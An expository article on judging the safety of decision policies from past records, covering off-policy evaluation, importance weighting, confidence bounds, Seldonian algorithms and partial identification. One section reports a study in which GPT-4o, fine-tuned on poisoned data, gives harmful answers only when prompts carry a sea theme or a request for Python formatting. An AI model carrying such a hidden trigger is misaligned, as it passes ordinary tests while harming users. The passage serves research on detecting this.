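# Judging the safety of actions and situations a policy never chooses

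## What it means to judge an action that was not taken

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as a hospital's guideline on when to operate or the program that decides which film a streaming service puts at the top of the page. The rule can involve chance, for instance by choosing one action 90% of the time and another 10%. To judge whether a policy is safe, people usually start with records of what it or an earlier policy did and what happened next. But those records don't show what would have happened if a surgeon had performed an operation they decided against, or what the policy would have done in an emergency that never came up. Statistics, machine learning, game theory and decision theory all study how to reason about these missing cases, but they use different vocabularies.

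### Policies and their records

Many of the terms come from off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would do from records that a different policy produced. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain it with the home page of a streaming platform. A user opens the page at some hour on some day, and that is the situation, or state (they call it the context). The system recommends an item, which is the action. The user plays the item or ignores it, and the system scores this as a reward of 1 or 0. Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in situation $x$. The value of the policy is then its expected reward,

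$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R],$$

where the average runs over the situations that turn up, the actions that $\pi$ picks in them and the chance in how users respond. For a question about safety one can score harm in place of reward, 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. The value is then a harm rate, and lower is better.

The logging policy made the recorded decisions, and the target policy is the one we want to judge. (Other authors call them the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy".) The method lets a firm compare candidate policies without trying them on anyone, which matters most in fields like medicine, where a live test of a bad policy can be unethical as well as expensive.

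Many policies act more than once, and each action changes the next situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions, and a policy's value is the expected total reward over a trajectory. Language models fit this description. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old one with the new token added. In their setup, the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

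The logging and target policies can also differ in ordinary language model training. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that training methods typically sample trajectories from one policy while optimizing another. According to Han and Hu, this happens because the software that generates text and the software that updates the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters, and because the copy that generates text may lag behind the copy in training. The usual correction is an importance weight, which adjusts how much each record counts according to how likely the target policy was to take the recorded action, relative to the logging policy.

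### One outcome per decision

Suppose a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and then takes a test. The effect of the program is the child's score minus the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard program. Nobody can observe the second score. This example comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) wrote $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome that a unit $u$ (here the child) would have under a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the outcome under the alternative $c$. The effect of the treatment on that unit is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. We can observe only one of the two terms, and Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

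The problem remains even when both outcomes seem known. If someone flicks a light switch in a dark room and the lamp comes on, Holland points out that we are only assuming it would have stayed off without the flick. We could not be confident of that if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. One way around the problem is to assume that a thing behaves the same way from one moment to the next. The other is to estimate an average instead of an individual effect, using some people to learn the mean outcome under $t$ and other people to learn the mean under $c$. Both depend on assumptions that, in Holland's account, the data usually cannot test, and averaging depends heavily on how people came to get one treatment or the other.

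Some institutions see outcomes for only one of the two decisions they can make. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail and credit as examples. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one learns whether that person would have appeared in court, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Outcomes that are recorded only for some decisions are called selective labels. Researchers found that testing a lending algorithm on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for everyone who applies. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) contains an extreme toy case, in which every model within a certain range accepts only one type of person, and all of those people turn out well. The records then contain only successes, and switching to another model in the range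 just adds more successes.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges three easily confused kinds of question in levels, from lowest to highest. Observational questions are about what one fact indicates about another, as a symptom indicates a disease. Interventional questions are about what will happen if someone acts: "if I take aspirin, will my headache go?" Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different: "was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl argues that information from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one. For example, a shop cannot work out from sales data alone, however much it has, what will happen if it doubles its price, because the earlier price rises happened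 in other circumstances and customers may react differently this time.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use an imaginary clinic to show how sharply results at the first two levels can conflict. Each patient has an age score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians prescribe treatment 0 to patients with scores of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 cures patients with scores below 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse. Park and Lee don't specify its cutoff, so this example assumes it cures patients with scores below 0.3.

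If the clinic gave treatment 0 to every patient, 40% would recover, against 30% if every patient got treatment 1. But treatment 0 looks useless in the clinic's records, where nobody on it recovered, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 did (0.3 out of 0.8). This is because the physicians gave treatment 0 only to people whom neither treatment could cure. If the records leave out age, then age is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and its outcome.

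A randomized trial would find the 40% and the 30%, which answers the intervention question. It would not answer the counterfactual question of whether a patient who got treatment 1 and did not recover would have recovered with treatment 0. Treatment 1 fails patients with scores of 0.3 and up, who are 0.7 of the population. Treatment 0 would have cured those with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, who are 0.1 of the population, so the chance is one in seven. If treatment 1 instead cured patients with scores of 0.7 and up, and treatment 0 stayed the same, the chance would be four in seven. A trial that does not record age would still find 40% and 30%, so its results would be the same for both clinics.

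### An action missing from the records

Off-policy evaluation is difficult when the target policy takes actions that the logging policy never took. For example, a maintenance program on a company's servers can either archive or delete each old file. It archived the file in all 100 recorded decisions, so the records contain no outcomes for deletion. Archiving did harm in two of those cases because another program still needed the file.

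Let $a$ be the true harm rate of archiving and $d$ the true harm rate of deleting. The probability of getting this particular sequence of outcomes is

$$a^2(1-a)^{98}.$$

The probability of the records does not depend on $d$, the rate at which deleting does harm. A world where deleting is always harmless ($d = 0$) therefore fits the records as well as a world where it always does harm ($d = 1$). Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should still think so after seeing the records, unless they have some outside reason to believe that $d$ is related to the rate of harm for the action that was taken.

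Suppose the company is considering a new version that deletes 20% of the time, whatever the file. Its harm rate is $0.8a + 0.2d$. If $a$ is 2%, the harm rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%, since $d$ could be anything from 0 to 1. A million more archivings would give a very precise estimate of $a$ but would not narrow that 20-point gap. A single recorded deletion would be more informative. If it were harmless, it would rule out $d = 1$, though a rate of one in two would still be quite plausible.

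This example violates overlap, which requires the logging policy to sometimes take every action the target policy might take, in every situation. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a target policy's value as in the sum above, into a part that the records determine and a part that they do not. Reweighting cannot estimate the second part because there are no deletions to reweight. A statistical model fitted to the archivings could predict what deletions would do, but Khan and colleagues point out that believing the prediction means assuming, without any way to check, that the model extrapolates correctly to actions it has no data on.

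These gaps are rarely accidental. Full overlap would require trying every action occasionally, which Khan and colleagues say can be ethically or financially prohibitive when the stakes are high. A careful operator avoids actions that look dangerous, so the records tend to have the least data where it is most needed to judge safety. Douglas and colleagues add that a firm often does not know, while collecting records, which policies it will later want to judge, so it cannot be sure which actions to cover.

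### A situation the policy never reaches

Suppose now that the maintenance program deletes files only when the disk is full, and that the disk was never full during those 100 decisions. It is true that the program has never deleted a file someone needed, but this would also be true of a program that wipes everything when the disk is full. Here we don't know what the program itself would do on a full disk, whereas with the missing action we didn't know what effects a deletion would have. The clean record covers only the situations the program happened to meet, and how far we can use it to judge the policy depends on whether future situations resemble those in the respects that matter.

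Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary food. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking, each in a plain and a sea-themed version, and counted misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or malicious ones). For three pairs of questions, they report a rate of 0% on the plain versions. The rates on the sea-themed versions were 4.3% for making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% for choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner and 8.7% for being bored on a fishing trip.

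In another experiment, the training data was up to 90% insecure computer code, mixed with harmless chat. On the standard test, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With an added instruction to format its answer as Python code, the rate at the 90% mix was 25.0%.

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have seen almost no bad behavior in either experiment. Dubiński and colleagues knew what to test for because they had planted the trigger, and they describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. The experiments therefore show that a model with a clean test record can still behave badly when the wording changes slightly, but they don't show how often this happens in models that companies release.

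Game theorists faced the same problem much earlier. In a game where players take turns, a player's strategy must list a choice for every point where that player might move, including points that the other players' moves keep the game from reaching. Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, discusses a game in which the first two players act so that the third never gets a turn. Either available move could be rational for the third player, and Bonanno doubts that there is a clear way to settle which one they would have chosen. He notes that "player 3 plays R" could describe a plan made in advance, what player 3 does in the most similar course of events where they get to move, or only what the other two players expect.

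The question is easier to answer for a language model in one respect. The model assigns probabilities to the next token after any text it can take in, including text no user has ever sent, so a tester can intervene, in Pearl's sense, by supplying that text and observing the output. The tester still has to think of the right text, and there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

### An alternative the agent will reject

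An agent making a choice has to judge the actions it will turn down as well as the one it will take. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann: "Making a decision means choosing among alternatives". Aumann concludes that the decider must consider what would happen if they did something other than what they actually do. The paper also quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who held that a rational person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if they performed each possible act.

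People routinely judge actions that were not taken, but doing so becomes a problem for an agent that can predict itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts a video game player, who stands outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results, with an agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about. For the second agent, its own choice is one more fact about the world. Suppose it can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The textbook calculation of the expected payoff of taking the five divides by the probability of taking the five, which is zero, so the payoff is undefined.

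The logging policy behind the maintenance records also gave deletion zero probability, but an operator could in principle try a deletion and observe the result. The agent's problem is stranger because "I take the five" contradicts something it already knows, and it can derive anything from a contradiction. Some agents that reason by formal proof can even prove that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing and take the five on that basis. This error is called a spurious counterfactual.

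Several kinds of evidence bear on these problems, and some carry more weight than others. Mathematical proofs establish what anyone could learn from a given kind of record under stated assumptions, and sometimes that nobody could learn it. Experiments in which the researchers already know the true answer measure how far off the estimates are. Intensive-care records cover real patients and high-stakes decisions, but the true answer is unknown. The evidence on language models includes controlled tests that change the prompt or transcript and observe the model's behavior, models' own reports of what they would do, and forecasts that developers made from real conversations before a release and compared with the model's behavior afterwards.

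## What statistical theory can prove from past decisions

Suppose the company with the maintenance program now has it delete a random 2% of old files and archive the rest. After 10,000 decisions, the records show that 196 of the 9,800 archivings did harm, as did 20 of the 200 deletions. The company wants to know how often a version that deletes 20% of the time would do harm. Because the records include some deletions, it can estimate this without running the new version.

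The new version is ten times as likely to delete a file, so each recorded deletion should count ten times. It is less likely to archive one (80% against 98%), so each archiving should count about 0.816 times. The weighted number of harms is 0.816 × 196 + 10 × 20 = 360, or 3.6% of 10,000. The unweighted rate, which describes the present version, is about 2.2%.

### Why the weights give the right answer

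Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Write $\pi$ for the target policy, $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $x_i$, $a_i$, $r_i$ for the situation, action and outcome in record $i$. The estimate from $n$ records is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated sets of records equals the true value. To see why, take a single situation $x$ and average over the actions that the logging policy might have taken there:

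$$\mathbb{E}[wR \mid x] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a].$$

The logging probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the target policy's value in situation $x$. Averaging over situations gives $V(\pi)$.

The cancellation needs overlap, because an action with $\pi_0 = 0$ never enters the sum. The argument also needs correct logging probabilities and no hidden confounder. A program that picks actions at random and stores their probabilities meets both conditions by design. A physician who chooses by judgment stores no probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them.

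Without overlap, the estimate is too low on average because the missing actions contribute nothing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that a lower bound on reward is still valid. But when the estimate is of a harm rate, being too low makes the policy look safer than it is. One remedy is to score each decision 1 if it did no harm and 0 if it did, so that the missing actions count as if they always did harm.

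### Sequences of decisions

For a policy that acts $T$ times in a row, the weight is the ratio of the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the two policies. Each of those probabilities includes the chances of moving from one situation to the next, but these depend only on the environment, so they cancel. What remains is a product of action probabilities:

$$w_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x_t)}.$$

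The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of how a disk or a patient responds. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance can be very large.

If a target policy always makes one particular choice in each situation, and a logging policy makes the same choice with probability one half, the chance that 20 recorded actions in a row all match is $(1/2)^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,048,576 and every other trajectory gets zero. With 1,000 trajectories, there is a 99.9% chance that none match, and the estimated harm rate is then zero whatever the true rate. If one trajectory did match and ended in harm, the estimate would be about 1,049, although a harm rate cannot exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the many zeros.

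Less extreme cases are lopsided in the same way. Thomas and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each on "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The weighted scores averaged 0.191, but the largest in the sample was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

Weighting each outcome only by the actions that came before it can reduce the variance. The third outcome in a trajectory cannot depend on the fourth action, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. In the coin-flip case, one trajectory in eight would contribute to the estimate of the third outcome, with a weight of 8. This per-decision weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. However, Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance still easily grows exponentially with trajectory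 length. Per-decision weighting also doesn't help when the only outcome arrives at the end, as in Han and Hu's description of language model training.

Self-normalized weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes, so a harm rate of 1,049 is impossible, and it usually makes the variance much lower. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as records accumulate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) explains that with a single trajectory the weight cancels out, leaving an estimate of the logging policy's value, and that the estimate moves toward the target policy's value as trajectories are added. This bias is a problem for safety judgments because a company with little relevant data will tend to find that the new policy is about as safe as the present one.

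### Outcome models and the doubly robust combination

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, then average its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. For sequences of decisions, the analyst models how situations follow one another and simulates the target policy in that model. This approach avoids large weights, so its variance is low.

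But the model may be wrong, and Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias. The first is missing data. If the records lack a particular action in a particular situation, the analyst has to assume what that action would do there, but can choose a cautious assumption. The second is a family of models that does not contain the true one, which makes the estimate settle on a wrong answer however many records there are. Jiang and Li add that the size of the bias is generally hard to determine from the data, so they consider estimates that depend on a model untrustworthy.

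The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For one decision, each record contributes

$$\hat V(x) + w\,\bigl(r - \hat R(x,a)\bigr),$$

where $\hat R(x,a)$ is the predicted outcome of the recorded action and $\hat V(x)$ is the average prediction for the target policy. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. If the model is right, the correction averages zero, even with wrong weights. With enough data, then, one of the two being right is sufficient. The analyst should fit the model on separate records, because otherwise the estimate can lose its unbiasedness.

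Jiang and Li extended this to sequences. Let $G_t$ be the estimate of everything from step $t$ onward, and let $\hat Q(x_t,a_t)$ be the model's prediction of the same total after action $a_t$. Leaving out any discounting of later rewards,

$$G_t = \hat V(x_t) + w_t\,\bigl(r_t + G_{t+1} - \hat Q(x_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

$w_t$ becomes zero at the first action the target policy would never take, and the model's prediction replaces the rest of the trajectory. In the coin-flip case, this happens within a few steps for most trajectories. The estimate no longer falls to zero, but for the later steps it consists mostly of the model's predictions.

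How much the combination helps depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In the maintenance example, even a perfect model, which predicts harm at exactly 2% for archiving and 10% for deletion, would reduce the variance by only about 9%, because whether a given deletion does harm is still mostly chance, and the weight of 10 magnifies that randomness. Jiang and Li prove that, in general, the method removes variance that comes from the logging policy's choice of actions, but none that comes from random outcomes or random changes of situation. They also derive a lower limit on the variance when the analyst assumes almost nothing about the environment, and show that their estimator can reach it in certain cases. An unbiased estimator can get below that limit only with further assumptions about the environment. Thomas and Brunskill later extended the method in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy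 Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. One version uses self-normalized weights, which introduce some bias but lower the variance.

### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarize the damage done by uneven weights in one number, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one record has all the weight. For the 10,000 maintenance records, it is about 3,770.

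The formula approximates a more meaningful quantity, the number of records from a direct trial of the target policy that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the derivation back to a 1992 technical report and found so many simplifications that they doubt the result is even a reasonable approximation. One problem is that the formula leaves out the outcomes, although the same weights can be adequate for estimating one quantity and very poor for another. Rare events are a typical bad case. In the maintenance example, more than half of the estimated harm comes from 20 deletions. Comparing the variances directly shows that the 10,000 records give about the same precision as 1,700 from a direct trial, less than half the number the formula gives.

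The formula also never gives a value below 1, even when the true variance is infinite and the estimate is worthless. So although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one is weak evidence that the estimate is sound.

### Bounds instead of estimates

For a decision about safety, a figure that the harm rate is unlikely to exceed is more useful than a best guess. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for independent records. If each weighted outcome lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true value is no more than

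$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

above the estimate. The same margin applies below it, for a lower bound.

Harm in the maintenance example is scored 0 or 1 and the largest weight is 10, so $b = 10$. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the margin is about 12.2 percentage points. The company can add this to the estimate of 3.6% and conclude that the new version's harm rate is at most 15.8%. A direct trial of 10,000 decisions has no weights, so $b = 1$ and the margin is about 1.2 points. The company would need a million of the old records to get the same margin. But the direct trial would delete about 2,000 files, while the existing records contain 200 deletions that have already happened.

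For long trajectories, $b$ is so large that Hoeffding's inequality becomes useless. On the mountain car data, where the true value had to lie between 0 and 1, Thomas and colleagues got a lower bound of about −5.8 million from it. They avoided this problem by capping the weighted scores. Capping can't raise their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191.

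They also tested the method on a simulator of website advertising, trained on data from a large company. The new policy's true click rate was about 0.43% per step, against 0.38% for the old one. It took 2 million trajectories of 20 steps each to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many trajectories within weeks, which no hospital could do.

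Many analysts settle for approximate bounds, which treat the average as normally distributed or estimate its spread by resampling the records. For the maintenance example, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of about 4.4% instead of 15.8%, which is far more useful and, with 10,000 records, probably not far wrong. But approximate bounds estimate the possible error from the spread in the sample. In the coin-flip case, if none of the 1,000 trajectories matches, every value is zero and the sample has no spread, so the approximate upper bound on harm would be zero. Hoeffding's margin would be about 40,000, which is too large to be useful but isn't misleading.

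### When to replace the present policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes deploying a new policy only if such a lower bound on its performance is at least as high as a baseline, such as the present policy's performance. If the scores measure harm, the upper bound on the new policy's harm rate must be no higher than the present rate.

The rule can reject good policies for a long time. If none of the 200 deletions had done harm, the estimate for the new version would be 1.6%, better than the present version's 2.0%. But the Hoeffding bound would be 13.8%, so the company would have to keep the present version. By design, the rule limits the chance of adopting a worse policy to $\delta$ but not the chance of missing a better one.

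The search for a good policy can undermine this guarantee. If a developer tests two bad policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and real searches try far more than two. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to pick a single candidate and the other four fifths to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee also assumes that the environment does not change between recording and deployment. Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as only approximate where it might change.

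*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) applies a stricter rule to systems such as search engines. The new policy takes over only when its lower bound is above the *upper* bound of the policy in use. If both bounds hold, the new policy must be better. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance of a mistake is at most $2\delta$. Once in use, the new policy takes actions that the old one rarely took, and so produces the records needed to judge the next candidate.

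This proof covers a single check, but the algorithm checks after every record, so the chance of at least one mistake over a long run could be higher. The algorithm also trains and tests the new policy on the same records, which breaks the independence that the bounds assume. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* has a milder form of this problem in its repeated version, which reuses old test data in the expectation that the benefit of more data will outweigh the error.

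### Safety constraints inside the learning algorithm

The deployment rule protects only whatever the performance score measures. A policy could raise the average score while doing more of some particular harm. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed learning algorithms that let the user state the harm separately. The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behavior, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The designer of the algorithm has to guarantee that

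$$\Pr\bigl(g(\text{policy learned from the data}) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability here refers to chance in which data the algorithm received. Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Much as before, the algorithm chooses a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on the other, and returns no solution if the test fails. The user only has to be able to recognize the harm in a record, not know how often any given policy would cause it.

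The medical example was a rule for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. In a detailed simulation of human metabolism, a standard learning algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and could improve on the initial rule with one to five months of data.

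They present this as a proof of principle that nobody should use directly in a clinic. The constraint in the insulin example applies to an average, so it permits bad days as long as they do not become worse or more frequent overall. The framework also does not help with harms that the user never thought to specify. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), other researchers build a similar limit into training by using the 2015 lower bound to constrain what a recommender system may learn.

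### Choosing what to record

All of these methods depend on the logging policy, and a company that expects to evaluate new policies later can choose it with that in mind. Douglas and colleagues worked out which choice gives the most precise importance-weighted estimate. If the designer knows neither the target policy nor how good the actions are, picking actions uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error. If the designer knows the target policy and the average outcome $\mu(a,x)$ of each action, the best logging policy is

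$$\pi_0(a \mid x) \propto \pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

A good choice of logging policy can greatly reduce the number of records needed. In one simulation, the target policy recommended only the best ten of 10,000 possible items. A logging policy that concentrated on the ten items with the highest predicted rewards achieved the same accuracy with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000.

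The formula's best logging policy collects at least as much reward as the target policy would, but when the outcomes are harms, this means it does at least as much harm. In the maintenance example, the company would delete about 36% of files, more than the new version would, and the harm rate during logging would be 4.9%, compared with 3.6% for the new version. The company would need only about a seventh as many records as it does when it deletes 2% of files, but each record would involve more than twice as much harm on average. Earlier work on "safe" logging, which Douglas and colleagues review, limits this kind of harm by requiring the logging policy to earn at least a fixed share of a baseline policy's reward.

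The formula also requires knowledge about outcomes that the designer rarely has. Douglas and colleagues found that using noisy predictions of the outcomes can make the estimate less accurate than one from simply running the target policy. They address this by moving the predictions toward the average for each situation, and moving them further the noisier they are. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate is the target policy itself, so indirect evaluation offers no gain in precision.

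Designers often use a simulator to search for a good logging policy for sequences of decisions. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that the simulator is wrong. Its algorithm alternates between searching for changes to the simulator that would make the estimate as imprecise as possible and adjusting the logging policy to make the estimate more precise under those changes. The user decides which changes to consider and can add a penalty that keeps the altered simulator close to the original. With importance sampling, a mistake in the simulator would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, because the weights contain only the action probabilities of the logging policy and the policy being evaluated. But the algorithm minimizes only the variance of the estimate, so a designer worried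 about harm during data collection would have to add a separate limit on that harm.

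## What past decisions cannot settle

Many companies and hospitals have only the records of an earlier policy, and earlier policies often followed hard rules. Suppose the maintenance program may never delete a file that someone opened in the past month. With all other files, it sometimes deletes and sometimes archives. A new version would drop the rule, and deletions of recently opened files would make up 5% of its decisions. For the other 95%, the weighted records give a harm rate of 2%.

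### Worst-case bounds

Call a decision supported if the logging policy sometimes took that action in that situation. Khan and colleagues split the target policy's value accordingly:

$$V(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{supported}\}\bigr]}_{V_1} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{unsupported}\}\bigr]}_{V_2}.$$

Here $V_1$ is 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%. The records contain nothing about $V_2$, but a harm rate is always between 0 and 100%, so $V_2$ is between 0 and 5%. The new version's total harm rate is therefore between 1.9% and 6.9%.

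Giving a range like this instead of a single estimate is called partial identification. The economist Charles Manski published such worst-case bounds in 1990. More records of the same kind would not narrow the five-point gap, just as they would not have helped with the program that had never deleted anything. A company that can tolerate 8% harm could still go ahead (leaving aside sampling error in the 1.9%), but one with a limit of 4% could not decide from this range.

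### Assuming that similar cases turn out similarly

To get a narrower range, an analyst has to assume something about the unsupported cases. Khan and colleagues mostly assume smoothness, meaning that the average outcome of an action changes only gradually from one situation to a similar one. Let $\mu(x)$ be the harm rate of deleting file $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ measure how different two files are. The assumption is that

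$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

for some constant $L$. An unsupported file can then be no more dangerous to delete than $\mu(x') + L\,d(x,x')$, where $x'$ is whichever supported file makes this sum smallest.

Suppose $L$ is 2, and each recently opened file is 0.1 away from the nearest supported file, which has a harm rate of 2%. Deleting the recent file then has a harm rate of at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.1, or 22%. The upper bound on the new version's total harm falls from 6.9% to 1.9% + 0.05 × 22%, or 3.0%. The lower bound stays at 1.9%, since deleting the recent files could still be harmless under the assumption.

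All of this improvement comes from the choice of $L$. With $L = 5$ the upper bound would be 4.5%, and from $L = 9.8$ upward it would be 6.9% again. The records can show that a value of $L$ is too small, if two supported cases differ by more than it allows, but not that a value is large enough, because the harm rate may change much faster among the unsupported cases. Khan and colleagues say that choosing among the values the data allow takes a "subjective judgement". In this example there is also reason to doubt a small $L$, because whoever wrote the rule about recent files presumably thought deleting them was different from deleting other files.

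Even the check on supported cases takes a lot of data. In one experiment on a standard biology dataset, $L = 2$ was compatible with the fitted outcome model in every trial with 4,000 records, but in only about 11% of trials with 10,000 records.

They recommend working backward from the acceptable limit instead of committing to one value of $L$. In the maintenance example, the upper bound is 2% plus half a percentage point for each unit of $L$, up to a maximum of 6.9%. A company with a 4% limit can deploy the new version if it believes that $L$ is at most 4, and engineers who know the files can debate whether that is plausible.

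They also tried the method on records from Yahoo's front page, which had picked featured articles at random. They kept only the records that a more selective policy could have produced, then used these to evaluate policies that would show some users articles the selective policy never showed them. With $L = 1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones. Comparison with the discarded random data showed that the fitted model's own predictions for the new policies were too optimistic, but a firm that had run the selective policy would not have had that data.

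Other assumptions can tighten only one bound. If the company assumes that recent files are at least as dangerous to delete as older ones, the lower bound rises from 1.9% to 2.0%, but the upper bound stays at 6.9%. The smoothness assumption is less useful when a situation has very many recorded features, because most cases are then far from each other and the bounds become loose.

### Long sequences of decisions

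Importance weights become unmanageable over long sequences, so analysts often model the value function instead, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a situation and then following the policy. To simplify this, they commonly describe each situation and action by $d$ numbers, called features, and assume that the value is a weighted sum of them. They then only have to learn $d$ weights for each step.

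Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this can fail under conditions that look ideal. In their setting, the value function of every policy really is a weighted sum of the features, and the records cover all $d$ feature directions as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary linear regression then works well with a modest number of records. But for $H$ decisions in a row, there are environments in which any method needs on the order of

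$$(d/2)^H$$

records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

Their proof builds such an environment. Each step has $m = d/2$ ordinary situations, which the records cover evenly, and one special situation, which they omit. The features of the special situation are a mixture of the ordinary ones, scaled so that its value has to be $\sqrt{m}$ times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary situation. That action leads to the special situation of the next step. So the value of the special situation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ with each step back from the end, or $m^{H/2}$ over $H$ steps.

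Suppose there are 20 features and 10 steps, and the policy starts in the special situation, so the factor is 100,000. If the average reward in the ordinary situations at the last step is 0, the policy has value 0. If that average is 1/100,000, the policy has value 1. In the records, these two cases differ only in how often the final reward is +1 rather than −1. That reward behaves like a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.500005 in the second, and telling the two coins apart takes on the order of ten billion flips.

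Good coverage of the features lets the analyst learn each feature's weight to within a small error, but that is not enough. The special situation combines ten features, and the errors in their weights can add up to an error about 3.2 times as large. A single increase of that size would be tolerable, but the estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next, so the error is multiplied by 3.2 ten times.

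Wang and colleagues also show that either of two conditions would be sufficient for an accurate estimate. The first is that the situations the target policy leads to have features close enough to those of the recorded situations that errors grow little from step to step. The second is a stronger assumption about the features, under which working back one step from any weighted sum of them always gives another weighted sum. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical hospital or website is this hard to evaluate. But it does mean that a good set of features and broad data are not enough reason to trust the estimate.

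The special situations in that proof were missing from the records. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that covering every reachable situation does not solve the problem. (Offline reinforcement learning means learning or judging policies for sequences of decisions from a fixed set of records.) In their proof, the records cover everything that any policy could reach, and the analyst knows that the true value function is one of just two candidates, but the number of records needed still grows with the number of possible situations.

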